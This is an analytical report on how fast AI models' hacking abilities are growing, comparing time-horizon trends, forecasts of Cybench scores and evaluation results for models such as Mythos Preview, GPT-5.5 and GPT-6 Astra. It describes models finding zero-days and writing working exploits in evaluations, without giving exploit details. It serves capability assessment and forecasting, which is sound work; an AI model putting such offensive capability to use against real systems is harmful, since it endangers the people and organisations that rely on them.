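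The token cap affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, compares the fewest tokens any tested agent needed to solve a task with the time the task takes a human. The relation roughly follows a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs between about five and ten times as many tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour, so it is more likely to reach a fixed cap on longer tasks. When an agent fails a long task, it may only have needed more tokens.

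AISI also recalculated the horizons with a budget of 50 million tokens. The 80% horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper than with 2.5 million tokens, because newer models gained more from the larger budget. If the 4.7-month trend were 60% steeper, its doubling time would be about 2.9 months. AISI does not give that figure, and its 60% comparison covers a different period from the 4.7-month trend, but the calculation illustrates how much the token budget can change the apparent pace.

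The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the trend's direction. The longest task AISI had reported in May was 12 hours, so the fitted curve has to extend past the observed tasks. AISI used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values of the curve's parameters. Such a fit can give a finite horizon even when a model passes almost every task, but the result then depends partly on the penalty.

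In its high-budget tests, AISI also gave models help that an attacker might not always have. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* explains that the testers told the model whether it had completed the task and let it keep trying if not. An attacker may know at once that a stolen password works, but some attacks give less clear feedback.

Neither budget gives the single correct trend. METR (2026) argues that when extra spending greatly improves a model's score, a useful metric must account for that spending. A horizon at 2.5 million tokens shows what a user can get from a fairly cheap run. The horizon at 50 million is more relevant for a well-funded attacker, though the model may be capable of more.

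### Independent estimates for hacking

Peters applied METR's method to five sets of hacking and command-line tasks in 2025. He found that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months and had reached six minutes for the best models. METR's horizon for software tasks was about ten times as long. That difference is weak evidence of which skill is more advanced, because Peters based many of his human times on the fastest teams in hacking competitions, who were probably much quicker than the professional developers METR timed.

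His trend also rests on weak data. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) acknowledges that each model had only one attempt at each task. He estimated how long most tasks take humans with the help of AI. A small model, o4-mini, scored slightly higher than the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a result he thought was probably noise. He left o4-mini out of the trend because he had not classed it as state of the art.

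Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, later made an estimate from a larger set of tasks, with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The study included all five of Peters's task sets, so it is only a partly independent check on his work.

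| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | From early 2023 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | From late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Peters | Hacking | 50% | From 2019 | About 5 months |
| Lyptus | Hacking | 50% | From 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus | Hacking | 50% | From 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR | Software | 50% | 2019 to 2025 | 6.4 months |
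| METR | Software | 50% | From 2023 | 4.3 months |

Peters and Lyptus both start with GPT-2, from 2019, yet one doubling time is about twice the other. Much of the difference comes from the old models. Lyptus gave GPT-2 a horizon of 30 seconds, while extending Peters's line back from six minutes in mid-2025 gives it a few hundredths of a second. Both figures mean that GPT-2 could do almost nothing useful in hacking, but on a logarithmic scale they are about ten doublings apart. The estimates that start in 2024 agree much better and are more useful for judging the current pace.

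Lyptus's results also depend on the token budget. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At 5.7 months per doubling, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

### Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The best evidence for a break from the earlier trend comes from tests of exploitation. AISI's time horizons for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are well above that trend, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reached a similar conclusion in June with a separate method.

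Epoch AI combined cyber benchmarks into an index called the Cyber-ECI, a version of its general capabilities index. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit the published scores. This lets researchers compare models even when they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch fitted a straight line to the index from early 2025 and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of it, meaning that the line would have reached the model's score about seven months later. The 90% interval was 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

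These figures are for the stronger version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April. An earlier checkpoint had cyber abilities very close to GPT-5.5's, and Epoch thinks this explains some of the disagreement about whether Mythos Preview stood out. The label "Mythos Preview" on a chart is therefore ambiguous unless the checkpoint is specified.

The trend also depends on which tests are included. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) that attackers had exploited. The model scored near the maximum on Cybench and CyberGym, so an index made only from those older tests could not have shown how far ahead it was.

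Epoch also had to decide what counted as a perfect score. ExploitGym's makers estimated that only 60 to 70% of its flaws allow a full exploit, so Epoch treated 65% as the maximum, which raises Mythos Preview's score from 17.5% to 27%. Epoch reports that its results would change little with any maximum of 50% or more. A larger limitation is that the index focuses on exploits. Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding vulnerabilities, because the rise in reported vulnerabilities might reflect greater spending on the search.

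AISI's and Epoch's findings support each other, but they share some data. The Cyber-ECI includes AISI's capture-the-flag and cyber range results, so an error in those results could affect both findings. Because the index also draws on tests by companies and academic researchers, a peculiarity of AISI's suite is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

Lyptus's data suggest that the acceleration began before Mythos Preview. The firm found that two models from February, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, were already above both of its trend lines. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quoted this finding in *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) the day before Mythos Preview became available to partners. At least part of Mythos Preview's lead may therefore come from a change that was already under way.

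The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, says the new capabilities were on trend. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee in June that they should not have been a surprise. The Forum says Mythos Preview's 93% on SWE-bench Verified was only slightly above the forecast for early 2026, but with a score so close to 100%, even a large jump in capability would look small.

Its evidence about hacking is a series of vulnerability finds. In summer 2024, an AI agent found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, during a competition run by a US defence research agency. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found 15 zero-days with AI in spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20 that summer. These finds show that the ability existed before Mythos Preview and was growing, but not how fast, because the teams searched different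 software with different amounts of effort. Almost any larger number in 2026 would have fitted the series, so it can't show whether Mythos Preview was on trend.

The Forum's case is stronger for software engineering in general than for exploit development. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software time horizons since late 2024, and adding Mythos Preview shortened it only to 4.0 months. But a model can be close to the trend in software engineering and well above it in exploit development, so the Forum's software evidence does not refute AISI or Epoch. For exploit development, the evidence favours a break from the trend, though the size of that break is uncertain.

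The size of the lead also depends on the slope of the earlier trend used for comparison. AISI's July figure for the frontier is roughly two hours with the 2.5-million-token cap. On lines that start from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, that is about 7 months ahead of the 4.7-month line and about 17 months ahead of the 8-month line. The agreement between the first result and Epoch's seven months is partly luck, since the calculation starts from a single model and the July horizons come from a different fit.

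A model that performs above the trend may be an isolated jump or a sign of faster growth. If Mythos Preview was an isolated jump and growth returned to a 4.7-month doubling time, a two-hour horizon in April 2026 would reach about 12 hours a year later. With a three-month doubling time, it would reach 32 hours. Only results from later models can show which is right, and AISI would need longer tasks to measure those models. AISI's July analysis produced a steeper trend by raising the budget, but it did not settle whether the pace at a fixed budget had changed. As of late October 2026, AISI's blog listed no later post on the doubling time.

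## The forecasts that were put on record before the results

AISI offered its doubling times only as a summary of past results, but other people forecast the score AI systems would reach on a specific test by a specific date. Most of these forecasts were for the best score on Cybench, the set of 40 competition puzzles, by the end of 2025. They ranged from 62% to 80%, and the later ones were closer to the actual best score, which was 82% according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

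### How to make a forecast and score it

The most mechanical method is to fit a curve to past scores and extend it to a future date. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but the curve reflects only the causes of past progress. If developers find a better way to train models, the curve won't account for it until new scores are added.

Survey organisers ask many people for an estimate and usually report the median, the middle answer. Respondents can take into account news that a trend curve doesn't reflect, but they can also rely on outdated figures or answer without much thought.

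A developer may instead work from a planning assumption, preparing as if its next model will have a certain ability without predicting that it will.

The simplest way to score a numerical forecast is to subtract it from the result. If a forecaster expects 62% and the models reach 82%, the forecast is 20 percentage points too low. This measure works badly when forecasts are near 100%, because a forecast of 95% can't be more than five points too low, however fast the models improve.

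An error in months shows how much earlier or later the result came than the forecaster expected. It is more useful to anyone scheduling work on safeguards, but it requires forecasts for at least two dates to work out when the forecaster expected the score that the models reached.

If the forecaster gave a range, readers can also check whether the result fell inside it. Over many questions, 80% ranges should contain the result about four times in five. The width of the range matters too, because a range from 0% to 100% always contains the result.

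### A trend forecast of Cybench

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, extended a trend in two steps. They began with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. The researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models by release date, and then an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score:

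rating = c × date + d

score = logistic(e × rating + f)

The values c, d, e and f best fit the existing models. To get Cybench scores for the second step, Pimpale and colleagues tested 17 models with a simple scaffold that allowed 50 messages and two million tokens per run.

The forecasters chose this method, which uses Elo ratings, after testing six methods on older results. Each test used data up to a certain date to predict later scores. The chosen method's typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predictions from the release date alone. Using a summary of each model's scores on other benchmarks instead of the ratings reduced the error to 8.2 points, but Elo ratings were available for nearly all the leading models. The tests covered six benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, and some of the predictions reached only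 two months ahead, so errors on hacking tasks a year ahead could easily be larger.

A February 2025 forecast put the best Cybench score in January 2026 at 55% with the forecasters' own simple scaffold and 66% with the best public scaffolds. The actual best score, counting results from anyone, was 82%. The 66% forecast is the right one to compare with it, and it was 16 points too low.

Pimpale and colleagues' forecast curve reaches 82% around July 2026, at least six months after the models did. This estimate uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which rise by the same amount every month under their forecasting method. The forecast was 66% for January 2026 (log-odds of 0.66) and 90% for December 2026 (log-odds of 2.20), a rise of about 0.14 a month. At 82%, the log-odds are 1.52, which is 0.85 above the January value, and a rise of that size takes about six months. The estimate is approximate because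 the researchers calculated the January score and the December date in slightly different ways.

The forecasters gave a 95% range only for the date when the best Cybench score would reach 90%. The range ran from April 2026 to April 2029, with December 2026 as the best guess. Mythos Preview, which reached Anthropic's partners in early April 2026, scored near the maximum on Cybench. If its score was above 90%, AI models reached that level about eight months before the best guess and no later than the first month of the range. If an earlier model had reached 90% before April 2026, the result fell outside the range.

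This comes close to a missed forecast but does not clearly qualify, because the date is uncertain and the test conditions are loosely defined. The higher forecast drew on results from many scaffolds, so it does not specify which one a later model should use. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their method did not account for the extra computation that reasoning models use, and that it "might thus be too conservative". They were right about the direction of the error, but they did not adjust their numbers for it.

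The same paper forecast a score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026, which matches the forecast that the Frontier Model Forum cites. The best score on that test at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast was about six points too high. The hacking forecast, which used the same method and was published on the same date, was too low by more than twice as much.

### What 421 people expected

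The largest set of recorded forecasts comes from a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. One question asked for the best score on Cybench by the end of 2025. The organisers limited the question to the original 40 puzzles, so later changes to the benchmark could not affect the outcome. Scores counted only if the model had worked without guiding questions.

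The median forecast was 62%, which was 20 points too low. The survey did not ask for scores at other dates, so its error in months has to be estimated. A logistic curve through the 35% that the organisers gave as the current best and the 62% that respondents expected a year later would reach 82% about 11 months after the end of 2025. By this rough measure, the survey's error in months was nearly twice that of Pimpale and colleagues, although its error in points was only slightly larger.

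Part of the error arose because the starting figure was too low. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured a score of 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error, assuming the institute scored o1 by the same rules and respondents would still have expected that rise.

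Respondents also had to predict whether anyone would publish the models' scores, since unpublished scores would not count. Epoch AI found that many expected developers to avoid reporting high hacking scores because these might bring more scrutiny. Some of the low forecasts may therefore reflect a wrong view of what companies would publish.

Respondents could add an 80% range to their forecast, and 130 gave a valid one for Cybench. The result fell within 91 of these ranges (70%), so those respondents had allowed for it even if their best guess was too low. The other 39 respondents missed in the strict sense, because their ranges excluded the result. The survey is good evidence that the typical respondent expected a lower score, but weak evidence that informed people thought 82% was out of reach.

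The 39 misses also shouldn't be counted as separate failures, because all the ranges concern a single result, and one unexpectedly strong model could make dozens of them wrong at once. Across the survey's seven questions with ranges, an average of about 77% of the ranges contained the result, close to the intended 80%. The share was lowest for AI companies' revenue, at 58%, and highest for SWE-bench Verified, at 87%. The respondents were therefore only slightly overconfident overall, and somewhat more so about hacking.

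The forecasters were not sceptics about AI. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the organisers had recruited mainly through their own newsletter and posts on X. Ordinary security managers would probably have forecast lower Cybench scores, but no survey of them is available for comparison.

The other benchmark forecasts help to show whether the respondents were too cautious in general:

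| Test | Best score given to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

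The median forecast was almost exactly right for mathematics and machine-learning research and seven points too high for software engineering. It was too low for computer use, but by less than it was for Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark. The Cybench error is therefore unlikely to come from a general tendency to underestimate AI, though one benchmark isn't enough to show that people regularly underestimate how well AI can hack.

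Two of the accurate medians also depended on luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%. According to Epoch AI, before the announcement the median mathematics forecast was about 30% below the eventual result, and after the announcement it was about 10% above. The combined median was close to the result because the two errors partly cancelled out. For RE-Bench, the result came from a model that ran only five of the seven tasks, and other strong models from late 2025 might have scored higher.

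### A forecast that came within two points

In April 2025, Dean (2025) predicted in *Security Forecast* that the leading American AI company's best model would score 80% on Cybench by December 2025 and 100% by December 2026. Dean wrote the forecast as a supplement to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress. He fitted a logistic curve to Cybench scores, much as Pimpale and colleagues had done, but did not use chat ratings as an intermediate step.

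The forecast is only two points below 82%, but it assumed different conditions. Dean was predicting the score of a company's best internal model, which may be ahead of anything the company has released. He allowed the model ten submissions per puzzle, with feedback after each on whether it was right, as long as the run cost no more than paying people to do the work. An internal model with ten tries would probably have scored above 82%, so the forecast may have been somewhat too low under those conditions. The cost limit could have lowered the score, but probably not by much, since expert labour is expensive.

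Dean also had more recent information than the survey's respondents. By the time he published, OpenAI had reported large gains on its own set of professional-level puzzles. According to Binksmith and colleagues, o1 solved 23% of them, o3 58%, and Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports, 70%. Dean was also forecasting only eight months ahead, while most respondents were forecasting about twelve.

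His forecast may also partly reflect general optimism about AI progress, since someone who expects fast progress everywhere will be right in the areas where it is fastest. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* records that *AI 2027* had expected 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, while the best score was 74.5%. The *AI 2027 Tracker* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put progress on the scenario's numerical predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace in February 2026.

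AI Futures Project notes in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that its staff did particularly well on the survey's Cybench question. Jonas Vollmer, who finished tenth out of 413, did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and two colleagues did worst on RE-Bench, in each case because they forecast scores that were too high. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, recorded her predictions on 13 December 2024. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she judged her benchmark forecasts "somewhat too bullish" overall.

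| Forecast | Recorded | Test and date | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median (Binksmith and colleagues) | November 2024 to January 2025 | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues, best scaffolds | February 2025 | Cybench, January 2026 | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| Dean | April 2025 | Cybench, December 2025 | 80% | 82% | 2 points too low, under different rules |
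| Survey median (Binksmith and colleagues) | November 2024 to January 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues, best scaffolds | February 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| *AI 2027* (AI Futures Project) | April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |

All three Cybench forecasts were too low, and all three software forecasts were too high. These six rows provide less evidence than six independent results would, because the Cybench rows share one outcome, the software rows concern one test, and some of the same people worked on both the survey and *AI 2027*. Still, these forecasters clearly overestimated AI systems' software skills and underestimated their cybersecurity skills in the same year.

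### Metaculus and the importance of the date

Metaculus, a website where users publish and update forecasts, also carried the survey's questions. A copy of its list from February 2025 shows an estimate of 62.3% for the best Cybench score, almost the same as the survey median. Only three people had contributed to the estimate, so it adds very little independent evidence.

The Metaculus page for *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* later showed an estimate of 82.6% from nine forecasters. The page gives no date for this estimate, so the forecasters may have entered it after the 82% score came out. Unlike the February estimate, it can't count as a forecast unless a dated record shows that it came before the result.

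Metaculus users who update their estimates become more accurate as the deadline approaches, even if they are bad at forecasting far ahead. A fair comparison between Metaculus and the survey would therefore use estimates from the same month.

### Questions with a yes-or-no answer

Forecasters answer a yes-or-no question with a probability. The Brier score, a common way to score these forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

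The survey asked whether OpenAI would report a model with a cybersecurity risk of "Medium" or higher, before taking safeguards into account, by the end of 2025. OpenAI's safety framework at the time had four levels, from "Low" to "Critical". The median answer was 60%, and three Metaculus users gave the same figure in February 2025. Deep Research reached "Medium" in the first months of 2025, and Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* shows that the question resolved as yes.

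The median forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, slightly better than a coin toss. It put the probability of the actual outcome above 50%, so the result was not a capability surprise for the typical respondent. The answers don't show whether the early date surprised respondents, because the question was only about the end of the year.

The outcome also depended on a decision by OpenAI, which both tested the models and assigned the levels. Sources disagree about the starting level. Binksmith and colleagues wrote that o1-preview already had a "Medium" cybersecurity rating, but Epoch AI lists the level at the time as "Low". Epoch AI's version fits the question better, since there would be little reason to ask whether a model would reach a level that one had already reached.

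Other recorded forecasts concern real attacks. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the RAND Forecasting Initiative collected predictions on whether a disruptive attack on critical infrastructure would occur. The attack had to disrupt services in a G20 country, so blocked attacks and data breaches that left services running did not count. The final estimate was 4%, and no such attack happened.

The Brier score of 0.0016 is excellent, but anyone who routinely gives low probabilities to rare events will usually score well. The forecast is still worth recording because it shows that forecasters did not always expect disaster. It does not offset the Cybench error, since a model can become much better at puzzles without anyone using it to shut down a power plant in the next six months.

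### Forecasts for 2026 that are still open

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest repeated their survey for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work. The survey closed on 25 January 2026, more than two months before Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview, so respondents could not have adjusted their answers to that model's results. Their year-end forecasts can therefore serve as a fair measure of what informed people expected.

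Dean's forecasts for December 2026 are also still open. Besides the 100% on Cybench, he predicted a "hacking horizon" of five hours, up from 50 minutes in December 2025 and 10 minutes in December 2024. The horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a top team of five professionals. These figures imply a doubling time of about 5.2 months in the first year and about 4.6 months in the second.

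These rates are close to the 4.7 months that AISI estimated ten months later. When Dean published, AISI had not yet released even its eight-month figure. But only the pace matches. AISI's task times are for a single expert, so Dean's five hours can't be compared directly with AISI's horizons. To settle his forecast, somebody would need to test models on tasks that five-person teams had completed.

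The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers software rather than hacking. The panel estimated the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's tasks by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours.

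The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about seven months. AISI had calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data since late 2024, and at that rate 1.5 hours in April would become about six hours by the end of December. The typical expert therefore expected progress to slow. METR published a measurement of Mythos Preview on 8 May, near the end of the survey, so respondents who answered earlier did not have it. A result above 3.4 hours would mean the experts' median was too low, but it would be a missed forecast only for those who had also given a range that ended below the result.

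The institute has also asked about hacking, but in terms of money lost. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI for 2025. The median expert gave one estimate for a world in which AI progresses slowly until 2030 and another for rapid progress:

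| Losses reported to the FBI | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

These forecasts will be hard to score. If the FBI reports $28 billion for 2026, both estimates will be off by $3 billion, and nobody will know until about 2030 which one applied. The losses also depend heavily on fraud. Many respondents expected deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the increase, and neither requires skill at breaking into computers. A rise in losses could therefore confirm the forecasts without showing anything about models' scores on hacking tests.

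### What OpenAI said in advance

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. GPT-5 had scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November. OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to "continue on this trajectory", so it was planning as though each new model could reach "High", a capability threshold in its safety framework.

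In the post, OpenAI predicted that scores would continue on the same trajectory, but it didn't give a score or a date. A straight line through the two scores would pass 100% in early 2026, which is impossible, while a logistic curve would reach about 96% in February. OpenAI gave neither calculation, and a later score of either 85% or 98% could fit its prediction.

The two scores are also a poor basis for a trend. Deep Research's 70% on OpenAI's professional puzzles came months before GPT-5's 27%, so they probably come from different puzzles or test conditions. A trend starting from Deep Research would show much slower growth up to November than one starting from GPT-5. The way models handle long tasks also matters. VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI coding grows teeth* reports that OpenAI attributed the next model's capture-the-flag results, its best yet, to the ability of that model, GPT-5.2-Codex,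 to keep working coherently beyond the amount of text it can read at once. A forecast would have to specify the puzzles and whether models could use such a feature.

OpenAI treated "High" as a planning assumption and said that each new model *could* reach that level, which would be true even if it thought the chance was one in ten. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the warning as a stronger claim, that upcoming models were likely to pose a high risk. A run of models below "High" would count against that stronger claim, but no result would count against the claim that they could reach it.

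Assuming that every model may be dangerous is a reasonable way to prepare, because OpenAI then won't skip safeguards when a forecast is too low, though it may build some of them too early. But outsiders can't use this assumption to measure how well OpenAI understands its own progress. If a later model scores far above 76%, the post won't show whether OpenAI expected such rapid growth.

Under the three grades, the post can't be used to show a missed forecast, because it gives no range for a result to fall outside. Its two scores could at most support a weak case of an exceeded trend.

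Dean, the survey's respondents, and Pimpale and colleagues all gave a score and a date, although none of them could test the next models early. OpenAI was able to test them early but gave neither a score nor a date. For each new model, it could fix the test conditions and publish a predicted score with an 80% range before testing begins.

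## What was expected of the 2026 models, and what was measured

Most of the dated forecasts concerned Cybench, on which the best models scored near the maximum by spring 2026. The results that caused alarm that year came from harder tests, for which expectations are less well documented. For some results, the only forecast was a trend line. In one case AISI reportedly made a firm prediction, but the press reports of it were published after the test.

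### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's published trend at that point had time horizons doubling every eight months. Extending that trend would have put horizons about a fifth longer than in February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks and on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated company network. On expert-level tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, the model succeeded 73% of the time. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025. On the network, Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

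The three finished runs are weaker evidence of progress than the averages. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had ten runs each, and Mythos Preview had all three successes. If the two models were equally good, that would happen by chance about one time in ten. The average uses more of the data because it also reflects how far the unfinished runs got. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more.

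AISI called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" but did not compare its result on the network with an earlier forecast. The April results therefore exceeded a trend rather than a forecast, mainly because the model was well above earlier growth on both AISI's time horizons and Epoch AI's index. The closest case to a missed forecast is from Pimpale and colleagues, who forecast a date range for 90% on Cybench that began in the month of the announcement.

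AISI also made two predictions in its April post, without dates or numbers. It thought more models with these abilities were likely, which came true in less than two months. It also expected test networks without defences to become so easy that they would no longer distinguish between the best models, so it planned to build hardened ones.

In May, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. It also finished Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. The older version had failed Cooling Tower, and a forecast that the model would keep failing would have been wrong within about a month.

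### GPT-5.5

A single outlier might have meant that Anthropic had found a training method that nobody else had. GPT-5.5 made that less likely. gentic.news gives these success rates on AISI's expert-level tasks:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |

GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview means little. All three percentages are consistent with 75, 72 and 55 successes in 105 attempts, for example five at each of 21 tasks. If AISI calculated them that way, GPT-5.5 leads by three successes. The 68.6% for Mythos Preview is also 4.4 points below the 73% AISI published for it in April, a larger difference than the gap between the two models. GPT-5.5's 19-point gain over GPT-5.4 is much better evidence of a real difference.

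GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones. gentic.news reports that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, while *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports 3 of 10. Either result is consistent with GPT-5.5 being as good as the first version of Mythos Preview. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model on individual cyber tasks and similar to Mythos Preview, if slightly worse, at a whole attack.

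According to gentic.news, AISI took this as a sign that hacking skill was emerging from general improvements in AI. If that is right, other developers can expect the same skill as their models improve, whether or not they want it. The similar scores of two rival companies' models support this reading but don't prove it, because both companies may have given their models more security training at around the same time, which would produce the same pattern.

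AISI's reading fits less well with another finding, that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend for software engineering but well above the trend for hacking. If hacking skill followed general ability, we would expect smaller differences between the two results. General improvements could still explain the gap if attacks depend more heavily on sustained accuracy, because a small gain at each step greatly raises the chance of completing a long chain. The test results can't show which explanation is right.

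GPT-5.5 was also above AISI's earlier trends and about three months ahead of Epoch AI's, but it should have surprised people less than Mythos Preview did. Someone who had updated their forecasts in April would have expected a rival to catch up. The remaining surprises were how soon this happened and that OpenAI released a version with safeguards to the general public while Anthropic was still restricting access to its own model.

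### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". A model can meet the definition of Critical in either of two ways:

- It finds zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, and builds working exploits for them, without human intervention.
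- It devises and carries out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

On 1 September OpenAI placed Astra at Critical.

OpenAI based its August statement on preliminary test results, so the statement is not a forecast. The company's December 2025 post came before the tests, but it said OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High. That did not rule out a higher level, so Astra's rating is not a missed forecast.

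The clearest measurement of the change comes from Irregular, which tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of challenges called FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench and the Atomic Challenges. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan, adapt and recover from mistakes during long attacks, and the Atomic Challenges test narrower skills.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
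| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

OpenAI's best score on FrontierCyber rose by a factor of two and a half in about two months, between the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in July and Astra in September. The gain was largest on Easy challenges. Irregular's predicted difficulty levels are also a kind of forecast, and below Elite they were nearly useless for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. Only the prediction that Elite challenges would be the hardest held for both models.

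The Atomic results show how much the choice of test affects the apparent size of an advance. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94% on network attacks, so even a far better model could gain only six points there. On evasion, both models had plenty of room to improve, yet their scores were almost equal. Astra was much better than its predecessor at getting into systems but, on this small set, no better at avoiding detection.

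Irregular's case studies give a better idea of what the scores mean. In one, Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that let it run its own code on the server. The flaw affected several release lines, including the latest.

OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected benchmark results, so it also ran its own tests of Astra on a new set of exploit tasks, built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while writing much less text. It also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. These results make it unlikely that familiarity with old flaws explains Astra's whole lead.

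SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, gives more detail about the improvement:

| SRE-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in a single attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Solved within four attempts | about 69% | 99.2% |

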